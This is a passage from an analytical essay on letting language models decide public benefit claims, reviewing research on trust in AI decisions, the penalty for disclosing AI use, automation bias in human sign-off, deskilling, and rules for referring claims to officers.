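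The model is not necessarily the less biased option either. Susienka gives the example of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. It was more likely to wrongly rate Black people as high risk and white people as low risk, although its owner rejects many of the criticisms.

The argument is weakest when no human would have looked at the case. In *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), Bertina and Shakeri describe people who ask language models about health, money and relationships because human advice is expensive or because they fear embarrassment. Bertina and Shakeri rightly object that nobody is clearly answerable for what the model tells them, but someone who could never afford an adviser had nobody answerable before either. A public agency can't use this defence if it dismissed the officers who would have looked at the case.

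### Why a claimant might prefer the model

A claimant could reasonably care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it. Suppose that officers wrongly refuse 5% of valid claims and a model wrongly refuses 1%. Out of every 10,000 people with valid claims, 400 more would receive the income they are entitled to if the model decided. Someone who defends leaving these decisions to officers would have to explain why those 400 people are better off being wrongly refused by a person who feels the seriousness of refusing them.

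An applicant might also value consistency. Her result should not depend on which officer opened the file or how tired he was, and treating similar people alike is a way of respecting them. Susienka objects that a machine could treat everyone the same and still recognise nobody. But an applicant also gets little recognition if she loses her pension because her file went to a strict officer.

Most claimants never meet the officer, so any trust they have is in the agency, much as passengers trust an airline without having met its mechanics. A chapter in *Trust in institutions and governance* (2020) recommends policies that make institutions more trustworthy and reliably show the public that they are. It also discusses when people are right to distrust institutions that lack such policies, especially people from historically oppressed groups. The benefits agency might publish independently measured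 error rates and, when it finds that it decided one claim wrongly, reopen every similar claim. A claimant could then have good reason to trust its decisions even if no officer had read her file.

If the model really made one-fifth as many wrongful refusals, this case would be very hard to resist, because wrongly losing an income is worse than not having a person consider the claim. Susienka's argument matters more when the model and a person are about equally accurate, or when nobody can measure accuracy because careful experts disagree. The warehouse worker's claim may be an example.

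### How people rate human, AI and mixed decisions

Experiments on what people prefer give conflicting results. Some of the results most favorable to AI come from studies of advice. Bertina and Shakeri describe a preregistered study in which participants compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 personal dilemmas with those of newspaper columnists. Participants rated ChatGPT's advice as more balanced, more empathetic and better overall, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human.

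Some of the resistance to AI advice comes from knowing that an AI wrote it. In an experiment in *Me vs. the machine*, everyone read advice written by ChatGPT, but some people believed that another online worker had written it. Those who knew it came from ChatGPT rated it as less effective, lower in quality and less authentic than the others did.

Findings on court decisions are similarly split. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* cites a study in which 958 Dutch people rated automated decisions in important legal matters as more useful than those of human experts. It also cites an experiment in which people thought a human judge's procedure was fairer than a robot judge's in consumer arbitration, bail and sentencing.

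*Heartless Rulez!* (2025) may help explain the disagreement. Respondents found AI more acceptable as a judge if it always gave the same output for the same input, and also if it could understand the feelings and motives of the people involved. A language model doesn't clearly meet either condition. Its answers can vary between runs, and although it can write sympathetically, respondents might not count that as understanding. Their approval of a perfectly consistent machine therefore may not extend to the systems agencies can buy.

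Research on grading is also mixed. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a study in which students lost confidence in their marks when they learned that AI had given them. The students also responded more favourably to human markers even when they couldn't reliably tell who had marked the work, so knowing that AI was the marker may not fully explain their reaction. Other studies in the paper's review reached the opposite conclusion about fairness.

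Two groups of experiments put money at stake. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) reports that people cooperated less in five games when they knew ChatGPT had made the other player's decision. They expected ChatGPT to be selfish, and their caution cost both sides money. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) examined what 2,658 participants considered appropriate when a model acts for somebody. One of its experiments used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer.

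People thought it was just as appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to reject it. They were less comfortable with models making offers. They also found it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if a model had made it, perhaps because people dislike a machine giving away someone else's money. These results suggest that acceptance depends on the particular decision. A review by Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, similarly concludes that trust in AI varies with the system, the person and the context.

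The evidence so far suggests that people don't trust mixed decisions much more than AI decisions, even though mixed decisions combine a computer's thoroughness with a human's responsibility. Mirjam Glessmer (2025), an academic who blogs about teaching, quotes a study of medical advice by Shekar and colleagues. Participants rated AI-generated answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, but trusted answers more when they were labelled as coming from a doctor. The label "doctor assisted by AI" did not significantly increase trust.

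All these ratings measure how much people trust a decision, not how much it deserves their trust. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, by Shekar and colleagues, reports a gap between the two. An agency whose claimants said they were satisfied would still need to know how often its decisions were wrong.

People's beliefs about who will assess them can also change the evidence they provide. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, participants who expected AI to assess them presented themselves as slightly more analytical than those who expected a human. The difference reversed when the researchers encouraged participants to think that an algorithm could also consider emotions and intuition. A claimant who thinks a machine considers only facts and figures might leave out how frightened she is of falling, so the model would have less information than the officer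 would have had.

### The penalty for admitting AI use

An officer who tells claimants that he uses a model may lose their trust. *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments in which people consistently had less trust in those who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. More than 5,000 people took part, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that AI had helped with grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less if their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less if the designers disclosed it.

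Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed its output, and it fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. According to EGADE's *I Use AI at Work*, a favourable view of technology and a belief that AI is accurate reduced the effect but did not remove it, while frequent use of AI made no difference.

Disclosing help from a person seems to reduce trust less than disclosing help from AI. In one experiment that Glessmer describes, students trusted a teacher who had used AI for grading less than one who had used a teaching assistant. Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted a human who disclosed AI use less than an AI system doing the same task by itself. If that held for benefit decisions, an agency that cared only about appearances might prefer to delegate the decisions entirely to a model rather than have officers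 openly take its advice.

In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust* (2026), Schilke and Reimann attribute the effect to legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing a job in the proper way. When they described a manager who used ChatGPT to shortlist job applicants, 76 of 130 people had concerns about whether this was appropriate. Some wrote that she was avoiding her own work or failing to see the real person behind the application.

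In a second study, 94 people read a letter dismissing a warehouse worker. Those who saw that the managing director had drafted it with ChatGPT gave him an average trust score of 2.38, compared with 2.81 from those who saw no mention of AI. They also thought he was less authentic and less committed to his job, and that his way of working was less typical. The sample was small, but a replication found the same pattern. Nothing suggested that ChatGPT had chosen whom to dismiss, so even help drafting a painful letter can reduce trust in the sender.

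Observers also think less of the ability and effort of people who use AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants, which Dolan (2025) describes in *People who use AI may pay a social price*. In one, 1,215 people read about employees who had help from AI, a colleague or no one, and rated the AI users as lazier, less competent and less diligent than the others, whatever the employee's age, gender or occupation.

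In another experiment, 1,718 people acted as hiring managers, knowing that their pay would depend on the candidate they chose. Those who didn't use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't use it either, while frequent users preferred candidates who used it daily. The penalty for using AI also disappeared when the job was digital and clearly suited to AI. Reif says the effect may be weaker among people who already know each other, because the participants were giving first impressions of strangers. A claimant reading an officer's letter is in much the same position, forming a first impression of someone they don't know.

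Part of this penalty is clearly unfair. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (Acar, Gai and colleagues, 2025), reviewers who assessed identical computer code rated an engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI, and the penalty was larger for women and older workers. Those reviewers could examine the code themselves, but the claimant can't examine how the officer read her file, so learning that he used a model may be relevant evidence about how carefully he read it.

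Doctors who say they use AI face a similar reaction. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, Reis, Choi and colleagues (2026) showed 1,030 Americans fictional advertisements for family doctors. Participants rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent than doctors who said they never did, and were less willing to book an appointment with them or follow their treatment plans. The effect was mostly stronger among people under 45, so it may not fade just because a generation grows up with AI. But real advertisements rarely say that a doctor never uses AI, so the contrast in the study may have drawn unusual attention to the issue.

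### Why hiding it can pay

These penalties give people a reason not to disclose that they use AI. In another of Reif and colleagues' experiments, 497 people imagined using either AI or an ordinary software tool at work. Those who imagined using AI expected others to judge them more harshly and said they would be less likely to tell others about it.

Hiding is risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when a third party exposes the use of AI. But the risk may still be worth taking. If disclosure costs the officer $D$ in trust, exposure costs $E$, and the chance of exposure is $x$, then hiding costs him less on average if

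$$xE < D$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that disclosure lowers the officer's reputation by 16 points and exposure lowers it by 24. Hiding then protects his reputation better unless the chance of exposure is above two-thirds. A claimant who has only one letter is unlikely to find out, so an officer who cared only about his reputation would say nothing.

Not everyone hides their AI use. *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring*, from the software company Atlassian, reports that nearly 80% of knowledge workers say they are entirely open about it with managers and colleagues. Some people who hide their use may also hide it in a survey, and telling a colleague is easier than telling someone whose pension you have just refused. Atlassian also found that the perception of AI users as lazy almost vanished in companies that celebrate AI use. That could protect the officer's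 reputation among his colleagues but would do little to reassure claimants.

In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann suggest that a strictly enforced disclosure rule could work because people fear exposure, and mention AI detectors as a way to enforce it. Glessmer doubts that such detectors are good enough. A benefits agency can do better by logging every use of its own model. But the logs wouldn't show an officer pasting a medical file into a chatbot on his phone, which he might be more tempted to do if he were embarrassed to use the agency's model openly.

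The agency has the same motive as the officer to hide that it used a model. The termination letters in the humanities grants case, for example, didn't mention ChatGPT. A claimant who doesn't know that a model was involved won't ask which documents it received or whether similar claims went wrong in the same way. She may trust an agency that hides its use of a model more than one that discloses it, even though honesty is part of what should earn her trust.

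A rule that put the same disclosure on every letter would at least stop careful officers from losing out to secretive ones. Trust in the agency might still fall, but O'Neill would not necessarily regret that if people had trusted it too much before. To be useful, the notice would have to state what the model did and what the officer did. A claimant would learn little from a sentence saying that a human reviewed the decision, because it would be equally true of an officer who read both medical reports and one who clicked "approve" after ninety seconds.

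## When human sign-off is a real check

The usual safeguard when a decision is delegated to a model is to have a person approve it. In principle, sign-off restores much of what delegation takes away, because the approving officer can catch the model's mistakes, has a career to lose if he doesn't, and can answer the claimant's questions. Lawmakers have relied on it heavily. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials can depart from an algorithm's recommendation, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

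Green concluded that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them. Assuming they can also does harm, because it makes agencies too comfortable with faulty systems and lets the blame fall on front-line staff. Green's evidence came mostly from risk scores and other systems older than today's language models. Similar tests with language models have since produced only slightly more encouraging results.

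### What the officer would need

None of the policies defines "meaningful", but Green found three ideas in them. Reviewers should understand how the system works, have the competence and authority to disagree with it, and weigh all the relevant information themselves.

To check the disability claim, the officer would first need more time. In ninety seconds he can read the model's letter but not two medical reports. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip checking when they are under mental strain.

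The person signing off also needs information that did not come from the model. If he sees only the model's summary of a claim, and the summary leaves out a letter from the claimant's doctor, he could study it for hours without finding the resulting mistake. The model's stated reasons won't help much, since they may leave out the same letter.

A competent reviewer knows the benefit rules, can compare two medical opinions, and has some idea of where the model tends to go wrong. He has authority if the refusal letter doesn't go out without his signature. In the humanities grants case, Michael McDonald had legal authority over the grants but gave way to the officials who had drawn up the list.

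Human sign-off is a real check only if refusing to sign leaves the reviewer no worse off than signing. Mock jurors judged a radiologist most harshly for overruling an AI that turned out to be right. Office routine can also discourage refusal. If accepting the model's proposal on a claim takes one click and rejecting it takes a form and a meeting, an officer whose manager counts closed files will tend to accept it.

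Even an officer with all of this could overrule the model at the wrong times. Green cites evidence that US judges often rejected an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which raised detention rates. The judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

### Errors corrected and errors added

In an invented example, a model decides 1,000 claims and gets 50 wrong. A human reviewer checks every decision and corrects 40% of the errors, which is 20, but also wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 19. The total falls only from 50 errors to 49, yet every decision now has a human's name on it. If each review takes half an hour, the agency uses 500 hours of staff time to reduce the total by one error.

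Let $e$ be the model's error rate, $a$ the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and $b$ the share of its correct decisions that he spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

$$a\,e > b\,(1-e), \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{1-e}{e}$$

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side of the second form is 19, so a reviewer helps only if he is more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. The reviewer in the example is 20 times as likely, so he barely helps.

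| Errors he corrects | Correct decisions he spoils | Errors left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 59 |
| 40% | 2% | 49 |
| 40% | 0.5% | 35 |
| 80% | 2% | 29 |
| 80% | 0.5% | 15 |

Doubling the share of errors the reviewing officer catches would prevent 20 more mistakes. Cutting his mistaken reversals by three quarters would prevent about 14, but might take less work, because a second officer would need to read only 39 files to check every reversal.

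The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. If the model made only 10 errors in 1,000 claims, the same reviewer would correct 4 and add about 20, leaving about 26 errors instead of 10. He would reduce the number of errors only if he were more than 99 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. If the 20 corrected errors were wrongful refusals and the 19 new ones were wrongful grants, the review would help claimants a lot at some cost to taxpayers. An agency could produce this pattern by having officers review only refusals, since any change would then favour the claimant.

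### How professionals respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can cause errors of omission, as when the officer misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, as when he approves a refusal that the file contradicts. Researchers usually measure it by planting mistakes in the advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors averaged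 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors given unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the recommendations contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches the benefits office. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food stamps and other benefits. Each caseworker answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. Most saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many of the suggestions were right.

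Caseworkers answered 49% of the questions correctly without a chatbot and 76% with one that was at least 96% accurate. They would have scored far higher by copying every answer. The next table shows how often caseworkers chose the right answer on the 35 questions for which some of them saw a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
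| Easy | 30% | 75% | 85% |
| Medium | 22% | 54% | 79% |
| Hard | 13% | 22% | 68% |
| All | 19% | 38% | 73% |

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot did the most damage on easy questions, because most caseworkers would have known the answer without it. Caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Their impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely tracked its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04), so they had little basis for deciding when to follow it.

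A reviewer who corrected 19% of wrong decisions and reversed 27% of right ones would turn the 50 errors in the illustration into nearly 300. This estimate is too harsh on the caseworkers. They advise on many programmes and don't decide claims, the researchers had asked them not to look anything up, and they typically spent less than 40 seconds on a question. Specialist officers who can consult the rules should do much better. But many real reviewers are also in a hurry, and more of the errors in this illustration came from reversing right decisions than from missing wrong ones.

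In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% over 736 decisions. They corrected 110 of their mistakes and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

The same results look different if the model is the decider and the doctor is the reviewer. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors ended with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases where the model was wrong, and with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 where it was right. So $a$ was about 34% and $b$ about 10%, which means the doctors were about three times as likely to depart from a wrong answer as from a right one. With a model that accurate,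 they needed to be at least seven times as likely for their review not to add errors. Their final answers contained 128 errors, compared with 92 if the model's answers had been issued unreviewed.

The doctors resisted bad advice less often when a source shown with it seemed to support it. When a doctor had the right answer and the model had a wrong one, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. The numbers are small, and a doctor who already found the model persuasive may have been more inclined to say that a source supported it. But the results suggest that a refusal letter with neat references to the medical file could be harder to review well than one without them.

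Experience only partly protects people from following wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust. When later suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. An officer who has watched a model get 200 claims right in a row has seen far more correct answers on which to build trust than those radiologists had.

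According to the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. The officer can check a date in seconds, but to check whether the claimant could hold down a desk job, he would have to redo most of the work the model was supposed to save him.

### Whether people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. People working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI working alone. That shortfall was 0.27 when the task was to choose among fixed options,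 such as granting or refusing a claim.

The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were more accurate alone. In one set of experiments, people identified birds in photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The pattern is a problem for sign-off because a sensible agency would let a model propose decisions only if it decided claims at least as well as its officers, and in such cases human review tended to make results worse.

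Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, and all of it predates current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to repeat the exercise for generative AI, covering 420 papers as of October 2026. The pattern was similar. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure comes from a small and possibly unusual part of the research. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports similar findings from medicine, where randomised trials between 2024 and 2026 did not show that doctors with a language model reliably beat the model alone.

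Human sign-off is sometimes a real check. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people working with GPT-4o answered more questions correctly than people or the model did alone. Those who benefited most seem to have questioned the model, checked for errors and relied on it to the right degree. They were already in conversation with the model, whereas an officer who receives a finished letter has to make an extra effort to question it.

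These studies measure performance, but an agency might accept a few more errors to have an officer who can answer to the claimant. That seems reasonable only if the officer has read the claimant's file and made up his own mind.

### Losing the skill to check

An officer learns to judge medical evidence by deciding claims. If a model proposes every decision, he gets less practice and may become worse at spotting its mistakes. A small decline can be enough to make review harmful. If the reviewer in the illustration corrected 30% of errors instead of 40%, he would fix 15 and add 19, leaving 54 errors compared with 50 without review. His approval statistics would look almost the same.

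The best-known field evidence comes from Poland, where Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors whose clinics had introduced AI for colonoscopy. The software, which is not a language model, marks possible growths on live video. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced the software and 22.4% afterward.

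Critics objected to the study soon after it appeared in August 2025. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the before and after patient groups differed in ways that affect how many growths doctors find. The study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and their detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly, which is odd if they had lost skill.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Less experienced doctors found more while they had the AI, but their results afterwards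 did not differ significantly from those at the start.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. Any loss of skill might therefore disappear once people go back to working alone. An officer who reviews a model's proposals every day is more like the Polish doctors, because he never goes back to working alone.

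Experiments with language models suggest the same, though they mostly test learning and persistence. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 1,222 people worked on arithmetic or reading problems. Those who lost their AI assistant after 10 to 15 minutes did worse and gave up more often than those who had never had one. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found that people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that their scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. Shen and Tamkin gave AI access to randomly chosen programmers, who learned less about an unfamiliar software library than those without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), which describes that experiment, cautions that such results don't establish a lasting loss of skill, and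 cites another experiment that detected no loss.

The greater risk to the agency may come from officers who joined after it adopted the model, because they may never have decided a claim without it. Veteran officers who stop deciding claims themselves have years of experience to draw on, but once they retire, the agency may have nobody left who can tell when the model is wrong.

### Making errors visible

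These reviewers may have failed for reasons an agency could fix. The best support for this comes from a trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors with training in AI judged six cases with access to ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how accurate three other language models rated the recommendation. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

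All the doctors in the trial had training, so it shows that warnings help trained reviewers. Training alone did not stop wrong advice from misleading the doctors in Pakistan. The warnings also work only if the other models detect the error. They may well detect a mistake that a researcher planted, but if all the models tend to give too little weight to a family doctor's letter, the light will be green and the officer will get no warning.

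Reviewers can also do well when they examine the evidence for themselves. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists used an image-reading AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, but pathologists became less accurate by adopting its error in only 12. In *Better Together?* (2025), Grimon and Mills report a trial with 4,681 participants that gave child protection workers an algorithm to help them decide which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, and the researchers estimate that workers and algorithm together would outperform the algorithm alone. Neither system was a language model, and neither trial asked people to approve a finished decision.

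Some evidence from ordinary work with language models is also reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by specialists who had received a chatbot's assessment of their patients with notes by specialists who had not. A statistical classifier could hardly tell the two sets of notes apart, so the specialists were probably not just copying the chatbot's assessment. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught a serious mistake.

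Review therefore seems most likely to catch errors that an officer can see once he looks for them, such as a missing letter, a misquoted rule or a wrong date. The warehouse worker's claim may contain no such error. If the model was given both medical reports and its proposal follows the one by the agency's doctor, the officer can judge that choice only by weighing the reports himself, which is more than approving a proposal. Other ways of dividing the work may suit such claims better.

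Green would require an agency to publish evidence that its planned human oversight works, and to get public approval, before using an algorithm for important decisions. The benefits agency could produce this evidence fairly easily by copying the experiments. It could slip claims with known answers into the officers' ordinary queue, some with a correct proposal and some with a wrong one, then count how many wrong proposals the officers caught and how many correct ones they overrode. It would have to repeat the test whenever the model changed, and at other times too, in case the officers' performance had changed.

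## Ways of dividing a decision between a person and a model

An agency that wants its officers to do more than approve a model's letters could, for example, have them decide before seeing the model's opinion, or let the model settle only the claims it handles well. The table compares seven arrangements for the warehouse worker's claim, including sign-off.

| Arrangement | Who judges first | Who can explain the result | What the record shows | Officer's time | Accuracy in experiments |
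|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides and the claimant may appeal | The model | Nobody, until an officer hears an appeal | File, prompt and letter | None without an appeal | Effect of appeals unknown |
| The model decides easy claims and refers hard ones | The model on easy claims, the officer on hard ones | The officer, on hard claims | Why the claim was easy or hard, and any reasons the officer gave | A full review of hard claims | Slightly better than the model alone |
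| The model recommends and the officer approves | The model | The officer, if he read the file | The proposal and the approval | From seconds to a full review | Often worse than the model alone |
| The officer decides and the model gives a second opinion | The officer | The officer | His answers before and after | A full review and a few minutes more | Better than the person alone |
| The model sets out evidence for and against | The officer | The officer | The arguments and his choice | A full review, with more to read | Better than a recommendation when the model is wrong |
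| The officer must commit or pause before seeing advice | The officer, if he uses the time | The officer | His first answer, if the software asked for one | A full review and a short delay | Fewer people follow wrong advice |
| The model only gathers facts or drafts | The officer | The officer | Sources, draft and his reasons | Less than a full review, in principle | Mixed |

People who approve a model's proposals tend to accept its errors and wrongly change some of its correct decisions. The other arrangements are partly meant to avoid one or both problems.

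### Letting the model decide some claims

If the model decides and the claimant may appeal, officers read only the claims that people contest. This helps direct their time, because claimants know things that the file doesn't show. For instance, a claimant may remember that she had to stand up ten minutes into the examination. Officers also can't overturn correct grants, since nobody appeals against those.

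The weakness is that many people don't appeal. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025) describes applicants for food stamps in the United States who could not check how their benefits had been calculated or understand their right to challenge the amount. Suppose the agency's model wrongly refuses 500 people a year, a fifth of them appeal, and four-fifths of those win. Appeals then correct 80 errors and leave 420. Researchers don't seem to have measured these proportions for decisions by language models. The agency could encourage appeals by including a simple appeal form with every refusal letter, and could have an officer decide the case again without seeing the model's reasons.

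The agency can also pick out doubtful claims itself, before any letter goes out. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tested this approach on fact-checking. They had a model judge 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, up to 50 times each, and measured its confidence as the share of runs that agreed with its most common verdict. The model judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Several people recruited online also judged each sentence, and their majority verdict was correct 80.6% of the time.

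Combining the people and the model worked better than either alone. Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when the people's verdict replaced the model's on the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the people 71.3%. Both were less accurate on them than on the rest, but the people's accuracy fell by much less. The researchers chose a cut-off that worked well on these same sentences, so an agency choosing one in advance should expect a somewhat smaller gain.

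Repeated runs reveal only some errors. In the invented test of the warehouse worker's file, the model refused her claim in 92 of 100 runs, largely because of a clerk's remark. Because the runs mostly agree, the refusal looks confident, and the agency would send it out. To catch such errors, the agency needs experts to check some of the confident decisions too. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) builds on this idea. Experts grade a system's answers by the standards they apply to their own work. The organisation then automates as many answers as it can while limiting the error rate among those it releases.

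### A rule for referring claims

How doubtful a claim must be before an officer should decide it depends on the costs. For a given kind of claim, let $e_m$ be the model's error rate and $e_h$ the officer's. Let $H$ be the harm that an error does and $r$ the cost of a human review. If the model decides, the expected harm is $e_m H$. If the officer decides, the expected harm and the cost of his time add up to $e_h H + r$. The agency should therefore refer the claim if

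$$(e_m - e_h)\cdot H > r$$

Suppose an error does 5,000 of harm, a review costs 60 and the officer gets 4% of such claims wrong. If the model gets 6% wrong, the officer prevents 0.02 × 5,000 = 100 of harm on average, which is more than the review costs, so the agency refers the claim. If the model gets 5% wrong, the officer prevents only 50, and the model should decide. The agency should therefore refer claims on which the model's error rate is above 5.2%. If an error did 20,000 of harm, that threshold would fall to 4.3% and the agency would refer both claims.

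The error rates have to be for the specific kind of claim being decided, because claims that are hard for the model are often hard for the officer too. If both make errors on 20% of claims with conflicting medical reports, referring such a claim to the officer costs 60 and doesn't lower the chance of error.

Sometimes the model makes fewer mistakes than the person. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that 4.7% of Claude Opus's answers on primary care cases were rated poor or very poor, compared with 20.7% of physicians' answers. If these were error rates, the left side of the rule would be negative, and nobody following it would refer an average case to a physician.

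The rule leaves out several things, starting with the chance that the officer and the model make the same mistakes. Both may give too much weight to the agency's doctor, for example. If the officer's error rate rises from its usual 4% to 5.5% on claims that are hard for the model, then referring the claim with a 6% error rate prevents only 25 of harm. He is also more likely to repeat the model's mistake if the file includes its answer. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models how a worker combines her own evidence with an AI's, depending on how much she trusts the AI and whether she allows for overlap between the two sets of evidence. If the officer relied on the same medical report as the model, their agreement should give him little reassurance.

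The agency must also consider how easily it could reverse a mistake. A claimant loses little if the agency corrects a wrong refusal within a week and pays the arrears, but if the correction takes a year, she may lose her home in the meantime, and the arrears won't restore it. The agency can include this in $H$ only if it estimates the harm honestly, and an agency under pressure to save money might treat a wrong refusal as harmless. Wrong refusals and wrong grants need separate values of $H$.

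The rule also gives no weight to having someone who can answer for the decision. If that is worth $A$, the condition becomes

$$(e_m - e_h)\cdot H + A > r$$

For the claim that the model gets wrong 5% of the time, an $A$ of just over 10 is enough to justify referral. If the model's error rate fell to 2%, the officer would add an average of 100 in harm, and $A$ would have to exceed 160. The more accurate the model, the more avoidable errors result from referring claims to an answerable officer. Nobody can measure $A$ as precisely as $r$, and people who think that a human decision is a matter of dignity may object to putting a value on it at all. But any rule the agency uses to decide which claims to refer implies some value for $A$. That value should be close to zero if the officer only signs what the model wrote.

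### Having the officer decide first

An officer who decides before consulting the model can explain his own reasoning, and his first answer remains on record. Deciding first may also help people use the model well. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* describes a trial in which simply giving doctors access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

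Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, had 70 doctors assess written cases in a more structured way with a customised GPT-4. The model compared its assessment of each case with the doctor's and commented on both. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see the model's assessment either before or after giving their own.

| | Average score | Average time per case |
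|---|---|---|
| Doctors without the model | 75% | Not reported |
| Doctors who decided first, then consulted the model | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Doctors who saw the model's assessment first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| The model alone (90% in the paper's abstract) | 87% | Not reported |

The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but doctors who saw the model's assessment first scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial is therefore no evidence that deciding first makes people more accurate. The better argument for deciding first is that the doctor forms an independent judgement that others can examine later. Mock jurors were also more lenient towards a radiologist who had formed one.

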